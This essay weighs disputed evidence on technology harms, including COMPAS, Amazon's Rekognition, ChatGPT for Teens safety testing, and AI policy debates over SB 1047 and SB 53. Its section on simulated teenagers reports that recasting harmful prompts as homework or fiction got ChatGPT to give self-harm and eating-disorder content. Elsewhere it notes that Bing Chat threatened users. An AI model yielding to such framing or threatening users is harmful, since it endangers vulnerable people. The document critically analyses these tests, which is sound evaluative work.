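
ProPublica's finding holds despite the objection. Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk score. A judge may care most about whether the label is reliable, while a defendant who isn't going to reoffend cares about whether he gets it, and which of them is right isn't a mathematical question. Both sides also relied on records of arrests and charges. If the police were quicker to arrest black people for the same behaviour, some of the recorded difference in reoffending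 came from policing.

Northpointe also made the weaker complaint that ProPublica had counted medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica repeated the analysis using only high scores and found that 16% of black defendants who didn't reoffend had a high score, compared with 5% of white defendants who didn't reoffend. The complaint was reasonable, but using only high scores made the ratio between the two groups' rates larger.

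Three years later, the economist Matias Barenstein found the most serious error in the data. ProPublica had accidentally kept too many reoffenders in its sample, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. This barely affected the comparison in ProPublica's headline, but it did affect the reliability figures that Northpointe preferred. A critic who said only that ProPublica's data contained a major error would have been correct but would have misled people about what the error implied.

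### Amazon and the audit of its face software

In January 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published *Actionable Auditing*, which tested how well five companies' software could tell whether a face was a man's or a woman's. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Amazon's software, Rekognition, was wrong about 31.4% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Amazon was selling Rekognition to police forces at the time.

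Matt Wood, who ran AI at Amazon's cloud business, objected that guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching a face to a photograph of a suspect, and that the researchers had tested an old version of Rekognition. He said Amazon had tested the current version on about a million images and found no false matches at the 99% confidence level it recommended to police. He also said another Amazon test had found no significant difference between ethnic groups in how accurately the software classified gender.

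Classifying gender and matching faces are indeed different tasks, and a 31.4% error rate in the first doesn't mean that Rekognition would misidentify 31.4% of suspects. But Raji and Buolamwini reported an error rate for classifying gender, and a perfect score at matching faces doesn't contradict it.

Testing an old version of Amazon's software could have changed the results a lot. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to 1.5% after Buolamwini tested its software in an earlier audit. Amazon might have made a similar improvement, and its gender test was the right kind of evidence for this, but it didn't release the images, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test. They had some reason to check, because IBM had announced after the earlier audit that its new software misclassified only about 3.5% of darker-skinned women, and Raji and Buolamwini then measured about 17%.

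Amazon complained in turn that outside groups wouldn't release their test data. This is a fair request to make of any auditor, but Amazon's complaint was weaker because it hadn't released its own test data.

Buolamwini replied that customers may keep using old versions, and that large errors in one of a company's face products are a good reason to test the others. Dozens of AI researchers, including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. The 99% setting was also less reassuring than it sounded, because an Oregon sheriff's office that used the software had told reporters it didn't set a threshold.

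In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms. Many of the algorithms made false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The tests showed that bias in matching faces was a realistic worry, but they didn't show that Rekognition had the problem, since Amazon hadn't submitted it.

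In June 2020 Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and in 2021 it extended the suspension indefinitely. It announced the suspension during the protests over George Floyd's murder and said it hoped Congress would pass rules, so we can't treat the suspension as an admission that Raji and Buolamwini's audit was right. In 2022 Amazon began publishing "service cards" describing the accuracy and limits of some of its AI products, including face matching. An earlier card with error rates for classifying gender would have been a much better reply to the audit.

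### OpenAI and the rating of ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study tools for users aged 13 to 17. In October the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated it an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. The nonprofit's report, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after it.

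The group's testers posed as teenagers. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts about mental health warranted a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. The testers recorded how often ChatGPT provided one.

| What ChatGPT did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
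| Gave a crisis resource of any kind | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The testers also found that ChatGPT generally didn't help with suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and the clinicians thought much of what it said was sound. The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to dismiss, although Common Sense Media acknowledges that a change to the underlying model, rather than the new teen settings, could have caused it.

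Testers examined the alerts that OpenAI sends parents when a teenager seems to be in danger. They created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and spent between five minutes and an hour explicitly discussing suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert. Two older accounts, which testers had used for weeks, produced four alerts in total. The group concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history and not on how serious a conversation is.

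Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the company welcomed "rigorous independent evaluation" but didn't believe the testing "accurately reflects how ChatGPT's teen safeguards work in practice". OpenAI said that much of the testing of alerts had happened before the parent and teen accounts finished linking, which can take several hours. It went further in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), saying that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", and that this made the findings "inaccurate". OpenAI said only that this "may" have happened, which isn't enough to establish that the findings are inaccurate.

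Still, the objection could change one of the results. An account with weeks of history has also been linked for weeks, so a delay in linking could explain why only the older accounts produced alerts. Looking at new accounts that had been linked for long enough would separate the effect of the delay from the effect of account history. OpenAI told Common Sense Media before publication that linking takes about three hours. The group checked, found that some of its new accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer, and stood by its conclusion.

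It didn't say how many accounts were in each category, which matters a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that a working system would send an alert in 80% of these conversations. If four accounts had been linked for long enough, the chance that none would produce an alert is 1 in 625. If only one had, the chance is 1 in 5. The group could probably settle most of this argument by publishing a table of each account's linking time and conversation length.

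If OpenAI is right about the delay, it has also identified a smaller problem with its product. A parent who linked the accounts one evening out of worry for their child would have received no alerts for the first three hours. OpenAI updated its help page to explain the delay only after reviewing the group's draft.

The delay also can't explain what happened on the older accounts. Before the launch, one of them produced two alerts, which arrived three hours and three days after the first serious message. The alerts after the launch arrived within an hour, which is an improvement. Critics can't fairly calculate a failure rate by dividing the alerts by the hundreds of worrying prompts, because a sensible system might send one alert about a crisis instead of one for every message.

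OpenAI had a better objection to the test of its age prediction system, which is supposed to detect children who register as adults. For seven days, testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, talked about middle school and said they were 13, but ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version. OpenAI says the system can take up to two weeks. Like the seven-day experiment on ladybirds, this test was too short to show what happens later. It does show that a child can say "I'm 13" and still not have the full teen protections a week later, though OpenAI says it adds some weaker ones in the meantime.

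OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in the hotline resources displayed to users under 18, but it gave no figures. An increase in the total could mean that ChatGPT had become better at recognising a crisis, that more teenagers were using it, or that it was showing hotlines to people who didn't need them. The testers saw some unneeded referrals, as ChatGPT gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that didn't warrant any. To show that ChatGPT had improved, OpenAI would need to publish the share of crisis conversations in which it showed a hotline, before and after the launch. Chakarian (2026) notes in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* that the company had released its first report on teen use, so it was willing to publish some data about teenagers.

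Some of the disagreement is about OpenAI's choices rather than the evidence. Teenagers could leave the study mode that parents had scheduled by deleting a word from their message. OpenAI confirmed this and said it was intentional. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, quotes Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media saying that parents who believe the announcements will expect the chatbot to tell them if their child is in trouble. OpenAI's earlier *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) had said only that parents "may be notified" in "rare cases". OpenAI can fairly say that it never promised an alert every time, but that is a reason to advertise the alerts more modestly.

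The rating also depends on a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, which testing can't settle. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* says the group currently expects a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, and lets severe failures determine the overall rating however well the product does elsewhere. Someone could accept every result and still think that a chatbot which usually refuses to do harm, and tells 94% of these teenagers to talk to an adult, is an acceptable risk. OpenAI could have argued for a different threshold, which would have been more useful than calling the findings as a whole inaccurate.

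### Can simulated teenagers tell us about real ones?

In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, also known as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, published a harsher report called "Safety Not Found". Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that the center's researchers set up four ChatGPT accounts for 13-year-olds, in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada, and tried 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They judged 41% of the responses harmful. When they rephrased the prompts that ChatGPT had handled safely, for example as homework or fiction, the harmful share rose to 82%.

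The 82% is easy to misread because it combines two rounds of testing. The researchers rephrased only the prompts that had produced safe answers, so the total could only go up. The percentages imply about 49 harmful answers in the first round and about 49 more from the 71 remaining prompts. Rephrasing therefore worked on about 69% of the prompts the researchers retried, which is still a bad result for a safeguard. The group's claim on social media that ChatGPT gave such advice "82% of the time with simple bypasses" includes the first-round answers, which required no bypass.

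The 41% also seems to conflict with Common Sense Media's finding that ChatGPT generally refused to help with these things. The two groups used different prompts and may have defined harmful answers differently. "Safety Not Found" counted an answer as harmful if it included enabling information, even alongside a warning. In the case in the headline, ChatGPT said it couldn't create menus around very low calorie limits, and then provided hypothetical ones anyway. That answer would be hard to call safe, but one with a borderline sentence and a crisis number would be harder to classify. Publishing every prompt and answer would let readers judge how many were of each kind.

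Tests with simulated users are evidence of how ChatGPT would respond to children, though a defender might say they don't count because no real child was involved. ChatGPT isn't told that a tester is typing, so a real 13-year-old who sent the same message from a similar account would probably get a similar answer. The tests can't show how many children send such messages.

To estimate how often real teenagers get harmful answers, we'd also need to know how often they send such prompts:

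harmful answers = number of messages × share that are risky prompts × share answered harmfully

Suppose teenagers send ChatGPT a million messages and it answers 41% of the risky ones harmfully. If 1 message in 1,000 is risky, they get 410 harmful answers, but if 1 in 100,000 is, they get about 4. Only OpenAI could measure the share of risky messages well. Even then, we wouldn't know how many teenagers acted on the answers or could have found the same information elsewhere.

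The tests are therefore good evidence that fairly ordinary excuses can get past a safeguard. Real teenagers may well use the same excuses, and Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested one to him. But the tests can't show that ChatGPT harms 41% of teenagers, or 41% of those who ask about self-harm.

Critics can also demand perfection. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) quotes the group as saying that "the stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once". No hospital or crisis line could meet that standard. It is a sensible reason to keep fixing failures, but nothing would pass if it were used to decide whether a product should exist, just as no study could meet the tobacco companies' standard.

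The group has fixed one weakness in its earlier work. Commbox's *Fake friend* summarises a 2025 study in which the group found 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) harmful. The researchers had sent the prompts through the API, the connection that software developers use, rather than through a teenager's account. OpenAI could fairly have objected that children don't use ChatGPT that way. Instead, in the statement quoted in FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*, it acknowledged that conversations can "shift into more sensitive territory" and said its work was continuing. The researchers used teen accounts for the new study, so that objection would no longer apply. Because the method changed, the fall from 53% to 41% doesn't show that ChatGPT became safer.

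### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Companies and their defenders can also attack the people behind a study. JTI called the British packaging review biased because its authors supported plain packs, but JTI itself relied on reports from experts it had hired. A researcher's support for a policy is a poor reason to dismiss their work on it, since researchers often support a policy because of what they found.

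In November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations that warn about AI and traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. She estimated that these donors had spent more than $1 billion, which Sacks called "propaganda money", on the risk that AI could destroy or permanently cripple humanity.

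The funding is real and worth knowing about, because organisations that publish the same warning may not be independent sources if one donor supports them all. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor by Weiss-Blatt's account, didn't deny that it funds work on AI risk and said it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks.

But Sacks needed to show that the money had caused the distrust. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in many other ways, including news media, politics and economic growth. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in support of effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the fears the donors mainly pay to publicise. Surveys of the same people before and after they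 saw the donors' material would be better evidence for Sacks's claim.

Even if he were right about the cause, that wouldn't show that the fears are wrong, and he offered no evidence that the donors disbelieve what they pay people to say. If paying to spread a view makes it propaganda, the same applies to spending on the AI industry's side. In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

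### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI had already used the courts to find out who was behind some of its critics. In 2025, while defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company, it sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of a small group, Encode, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin said it asked for Encode's private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law the group had supported. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another small group critical of OpenAI, said the company wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former employees his group had talked to about the restructuring.

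Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case. He said several groups had begun to oppose the restructuring after Musk sued, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them and whether Musk was involved. He added that using a deputy to deliver a subpoena is normal.

This explanation is partly convincing. If Musk, who owns a competing AI company, had secretly paid apparently independent groups to support his lawsuit, that would have mattered to the court and the public. One of the seven groups, the Future of Life Institute, had received $10 million from Musk in 2015. It was therefore fair to ask each group about its dealings with Musk, even though Encode and the Midas Project both said he didn't fund them.

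It's much harder to see why OpenAI needed messages about SB 53 or a list of journalists. Neither would show who had paid for a brief about OpenAI's structure, and both would help a company that wanted to know what its critics were planning. The wider requests could also discourage people from talking to the groups, whatever OpenAI intended. Lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, so the broad requests are weak evidence that OpenAI planned to intimidate anyone. But OpenAI could have asked only about Musk. Joshua Achiam, who led the company's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

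### Syngenta and Tyrone Hayes

Syngenta, a maker of the weedkiller atrazine, planned a campaign against Tyrone Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley. Hayes had done research for atrazine's makers, and in 2002 he reported that tiny amounts of the chemical could make male frogs develop female features. Water suppliers later sued Syngenta, and the case exposed internal papers about the campaign, which Rachel Aviv described in *The New Yorker* in 2014.

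Syngenta's communications manager wrote in her notes that the first goal in dealing with Hayes was to discredit him. The ideas included having outsiders audit his work, asking journals to retract it, and investigating his funding and his wife. The company also commissioned a psychological profile of him and bought advertisements that appeared when people searched for his name.

Some of these ideas could have been legitimate. A company that thinks a study is wrong should want an honest audit of it, and Hayes's findings needed checking. Other researchers, some of them paid by Syngenta, had failed to reproduce some of his results, and in 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that atrazine didn't harm frogs' sexual development. Hayes also sent Syngenta's staff crude and taunting emails, which made him an easier target, but neither his personality nor his wife was relevant to whether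 atrazine harms frogs.

The papers are damaging because they put discrediting Hayes ahead of any finding about his work. No comparable document has emerged about OpenAI's subpoenas, so it would be unfair to equate them with the plan against Hayes. Recipients can also object to a subpoena, and a court can limit it, while Hayes could not challenge a plan he didn't know about.

### When it's fair to ask who pays

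Funding is worth asking about when we have to take some of a person's work on trust. Few readers can repeat a study with 4,000 prompts, so they rely on the testers to have chosen the prompts fairly and reported the inconvenient results. Funding matters even more when someone presents themselves as independent, as academics who write about AI policy usually do. It matters much less when anyone can check the work, as they could with ProPublica's data.

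It also matters which way a group's funding would be likely to bias its findings. ABC News reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose products it rates. If the group had praised ChatGPT for Teens, critics would have cited OpenAI's money, and they would have been right to look harder at the tests. Since the group gave the product its worst rating, OpenAI's money is hardly a reason to suspect it of being unfair to OpenAI. Money from OpenAI's competitors could be a reason, so the group should make it easy to see which companies pay and how much.

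The Center for Countering Digital Harm has an interest too. According to Newsroom America, the center says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI, and striking numbers are useful in a lawsuit. Readers should therefore look closely at how the center defined a harmful answer, as they would if a company published a flattering safety score just before a trial.

Critics of AI companies sometimes treat "the company paid for it" as a rebuttal. Anyone who dismissed Northpointe's 2016 reply to ProPublica for that reason would have missed a theorem about fairness.

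## Asking for more evidence before making rules

A few good studies rarely settle how dangerous a technology is, so opponents of a new law can nearly always say that lawmakers should wait until researchers know more. Tobacco companies made this argument for decades. But governments sometimes pass expensive laws against the wrong danger, and people who want to prevent that also ask for more evidence.

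### The case for waiting

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) made the best version of this argument about AI in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. The seventeen researchers, most of them at American universities, wrote that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence of risk. They warned that a major law could do more harm than good if lawmakers didn't understand the risks it was meant to reduce.

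The group didn't say which policies count as highly committal, but a law that is expensive and hard to undo presumably does. Such a law could cover the wrong models. American and European rules at the time applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing, 10²⁶ operations in the United States and 10²⁵ in Europe, and the group saw no solid evidence for either number. A model between the two thresholds counted as risky enough for special rules in Europe but not in the United States.

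The group wanted governments to take some steps in the meantime. They called for research on marginal risk and a system for reporting harm, and said that transparency requirements would help. They also proposed that people agree in advance on which evidence would justify which response. Two people who disagree about whether AI will ever help someone build a biological weapon can still agree on what a government should do if a test shows that it can. Without such an agreement, opponents of a law can keep asking for more evidence no matter how much they get.

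### California's SB 1047

The argument mattered in 2024 because California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risks from AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors and report serious incidents. The state could have sued them over a disaster. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that companies wouldn't need a licence.

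OpenAI and Meta opposed California's AI bill (Bloomberg Government, *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act*, 2024). Google also opposed it (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill's requirements "premature".

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' science committee, wrote to the bill's author that August. She said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models could cause mass casualties, but "ample evidence" of AI causing discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She complained that the bill told companies to follow testing guidance that nobody had written yet. She supported a few parts, including whistleblower protections, but wanted the legislature to set the bill aside for further study.

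Her complaint about the guidance was a good one, because a company can't comply with a standard that doesn't exist. The lack of evidence about mass casualties was a weaker objection, because the bill was supposed to prevent a first disaster, and there can be no record of one before it happens. Tests of what models can do might provide earlier evidence, but companies mostly decided which tests to run and which results to publish.

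Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, though people quote the line about evidence as a call to wait. One of his main objections was that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. This objection was also speculative, so he required stronger evidence for the bill than he gave against it.

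### The case against waiting

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policymakers need evidence. But they worry that the evidence we have is biased, so lawmakers who insist on a lot of evidence will neglect some risks.

The evidence is biased partly because companies control much of what outsiders can learn. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Such a report might have helped other developers avoid the same mistake.

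Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a possible fault may later persuade a jury, and companies have sometimes lost cases because of their own internal discussions of risk. A company that looks hard for problems can therefore do worse in court than one that doesn't, unless the law requires both to look.

Other harms are hard to measure. Developers can easily check whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group and train it not to, but models trained this way still show subtler biases in how they describe people. A government that acted only on harms researchers had measured well would probably address the insults but miss these subtler biases.

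Evidence of safety can also mislead before a first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Even if each flight had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, a shuttle would complete nine in a row about 39% of the time. Casper and colleagues say the successes led engineers to neglect warnings, but engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had advised against launching in the cold. Managers overruled them after a discussion in which the engineers felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe.

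Asking for evidence doesn't settle which harms already have it. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a technology adviser, as saying there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of AI discrimination. Lofgren thought the evidence was ample and wanted lawmakers to concentrate on discrimination. The newsletter Transformer observed in 2024 that many of the people calling for evidence-based policy already doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

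### Three quotations without labels

Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the subjects blacked out and ask readers to guess which are about AI and which come from the campaigns over tobacco and climate. In one, the speaker opposes any action that lacks "reasonably positive evidence". In another, the writer says the science is "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". In the third, the writers accept that a risk might justify a precaution, "but current evidence suggests otherwise".

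| Year | Who | Subject | What scientists knew by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | A cancer doctor testifying to Congress | Smoking | The Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer in men |
| 1990 | Fred Singer, a physicist who opposed action on climate change | Global warming | Scientists were confident that greenhouse gases would warm the planet, but couldn't yet clearly detect the effect in temperature records |
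| 2024 | Lofgren and other members of Congress | SB 1047 | Researchers disagreed about whether AI could cause mass casualties |

Honest and dishonest people ask for evidence in the same words, so the similar wording can't show that Lofgren was wrong to ask for it. The doctor was wrong in 1965 because the evidence he asked for already existed, and readers can't tell that when the subject is blacked out.

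All the historical examples also come from people who turned out to be wrong. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the vaccine gave roughly 1 in 100,000 of them a paralysing nerve disease. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, had suggested stockpiling the swine flu vaccine until the flu began to spread, which might have sounded like Singer's advice to someone who didn't know the subject.

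The trimmed quotation from 2024 also leaves out what the evidence was about. A nearly identical sentence in Lofgren's earlier letter refers to the risk of open models, which anyone can download and modify. She supported it with a government review, published the month before, that recommended monitoring these models instead of restricting them. She wasn't claiming that AI in general is safe. Casper and colleagues warn readers against drawing conclusions from quotes out of context, and they don't say that Lofgren was acting in bad faith.

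They end with a remark by S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regret helping the company delay action on smoking. He called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". He saw this happen inside the company, so his account of tobacco is valuable, but "always" is too strong, as Sabin's advice shows.

### Undisclosed ties to industry

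Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen researchers who wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had undisclosed ties to companies that AI laws might affect. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. The article listed only their academic posts. In October 2024 the group added a note that several authors had other affiliations, but didn't name them.

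This was a failing, because a policymaker who reads an appeal from seventeen professors will reasonably assume that none of them runs AI research at Meta. But it doesn't make the argument wrong, and Casper and colleagues reported no such tie for twelve of the seventeen.

In July 2025, the same seventeen and three new co-authors published a longer version, which was the nearest thing to a reply. This time they listed their commercial roles. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to hold off regulation, and they recommended that governments require big AI companies to tell the public more about their safety practices. In 2024 they had said only that such requirements would help and that many details needed more study.

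### Rules that produce evidence and rules that restrict products

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Most of the process rules they recommend for AI would make companies produce information, for example by registering large models, assessing their risks and reporting serious incidents.

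They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to pass a process rule sooner. Suppose, for example, that a product might be harmful. If it is, it will do $50 million of harm a year for two years, and then everyone will know it is harmful. Restricting it would prevent the harm but cost people $20 million a year in lost benefits.

| | The harm is real | The harm isn't real |
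|---|---|---|
| Act: restrict the product for two years | $40 million in lost benefits | $40 million in lost benefits |
| Wait for two years | $100 million in harm | No cost |

Restricting the product is cheaper on average than waiting only if there is more than a 40% chance that the harm is real. If the chance is 20%, waiting costs an average of $20 million, half as much as restricting it.

Now suppose a disclosure rule costs $1 million and would reveal after one year whether the harm is real. If it is, the total cost is $71 million: $1 million for the rule, $50 million for the first year's harm and $20 million for restricting the product in the second year. If the harm isn't real, the only cost is the $1 million. With a 20% chance of harm, the expected cost is $15 million, which is lower than for either acting or waiting. The disclosure rule beats waiting whenever the chance of harm is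 above about 3%, so evidence far too weak to justify the restriction can still justify disclosure. This is another example of inductive risk, since a decision needs less evidence when a mistake would cost less.

The example holds only if the disclosure rule is cheap and works in time. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering models "practically negligible". That may be true of registration, but it isn't true of every process rule. A US government system for reporting cyberattacks is estimated to cost billions of dollars to run over ten years. Officials can also receive so many trivial reports that they miss the important ones.

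Timing is an even bigger problem. If the whole $100 million of harm happened on a single day in the first year, a report at the end of that year would come too late. Lawmakers would have to decide on weak evidence whether to impose restrictions or wait. People who want urgent limits on AI think some of its risks are like this.

SB 1047's audits and incident reports would have produced evidence, while its shutdown requirement and its liability for disasters would have restricted what companies could build and release. Lofgren's argument about thin evidence was therefore a reasonable objection to the restrictions but a poor one to the audits and incident reports.

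### What California did next

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders to prepare a report on how to govern AI. The result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. Bommasani had also led the group that asked for a high standard of evidence.

They argued that evidence includes more than harm that has already happened. They wrote that we don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They also reported that the evidence had changed since the veto. In April 2025, for instance, less than a year after Lofgren's remark about "little scientific evidence," OpenAI had said that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

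The California report cited tobacco and fossil fuel companies as examples of companies that knew more than the public. When Congress required a warning on cigarette packets, tobacco companies whose own research had confirmed the dangers lobbied for a single mild sentence and fought stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones that South Dakota had considered. In 1968, an oil industry group commissioned a report that linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. An engineer later told the group's task force that warming could halt world economic growth, and six months after that, in 1980, the group published a booklet that played down the danger.

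The report said it wasn't suggesting that AI companies have the same motives. Some people who commented on a draft still thought the comparison was unfair, because AI companies publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models. But the comparison only requires that a company, whatever its motives, knows things the public doesn't and would lose money if they came out. Both were clearly true of AI companies. On a 2024 index of how much the main developers disclose, they scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing how their models affect the world after release.

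In July 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, turned another of his bills, SB 53, into a disclosure bill. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* says the new provisions drew on the report. Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The law makes the largest AI companies publish how they manage catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't make them liable for disasters or require them to be able to shut a model down.

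The law is weaker than its supporters wanted, even as a way to collect evidence. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of workers it protects as whistleblowers. The final text mainly covers employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who discovered a danger might not qualify. Opponents of SB 1047 can't easily defend that change by saying there was too little evidence, since whistleblowers are a source of evidence.

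California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and other states have copied its approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California has since passed laws setting standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

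How much SB 53 reveals will depend on how officials apply it. An incident report, for example, is useful only if someone in government has the time and expertise to investigate it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Marta Ziosi and twelve co-authors, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI policy around the world. Three of the co-authors also worked on the California report.

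### Taking AI seriously without accepting the urgent case

People can want more evidence before making rules and still believe that AI is powerful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit how fast AI changes society. An AI system might discover a drug in a week, but testing it on patients would still take years unless regulators found a safe way to speed up the trials.

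They disagree both with those who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and with those who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. Two of the three, Bommasani and Narayanan, were among the seventeen researchers who asked in 2024 for strong evidence.

Kapoor and colleagues' approach to self-improving AI is a good example of asking for evidence and then collecting it. Many forecasts of an explosion in AI progress assume that AI will soon do AI research by itself. The group takes this seriously enough to test it, by giving AI agents long, open-ended research projects. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Newer models may already do better, and the group plans to repeat the tests regularly to give early warning.

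Kapoor and colleagues also want governments to make society more resilient, which doesn't require agreement on forecasts first. Better security for hospital computers would help against human hackers even if AI never became good at hacking. Someone who expects a sudden catastrophe could fairly reply that resilience takes years to build and that an early warning might come too late. If Kapoor and colleagues are wrong about how slowly society will change, their mistake could lead to serious harm.

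### Who supports the rules that would produce the evidence?

The best sign that a call for evidence is sincere is that the person making it supports rules that would produce that evidence. Bommasani and his colleagues support such rules, and so does Newsom, who commissioned a report and signed a disclosure law based on it.

In 2024, Lofgren opposed California's SB 1047 but said she supported its whistleblower protections. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, she added in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that Congress should handle the issue. That is a fair position for someone who then tries to pass a national law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, made this point after the veto. It wrote to the members of Congress who had opposed the bill and asked them to lead on the parts they had said they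 liked, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*.

Companies' positions on particular bills are more informative than their general statements, since almost every AI company says it favours transparency. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI didn't, and instead asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed up to similar federal or European ones. Avoiding duplicate paperwork is a reasonable aim, but California would have received less information if the other rules required less disclosure or let a company withdraw whenever it liked.

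A company that opposes every disclosure bill might have good reasons, such as protecting its security or its users' privacy, but it should be able to describe a bill it would accept. Supporting a bill doesn't prove that a company is sincere, because a weak law may require only documents the company already publishes. Companies can also release their own figures without a law requiring it.

Critics should pass the same test. Campaigners who want a product banned should support studies that might show it is safe and say what result would change their minds.

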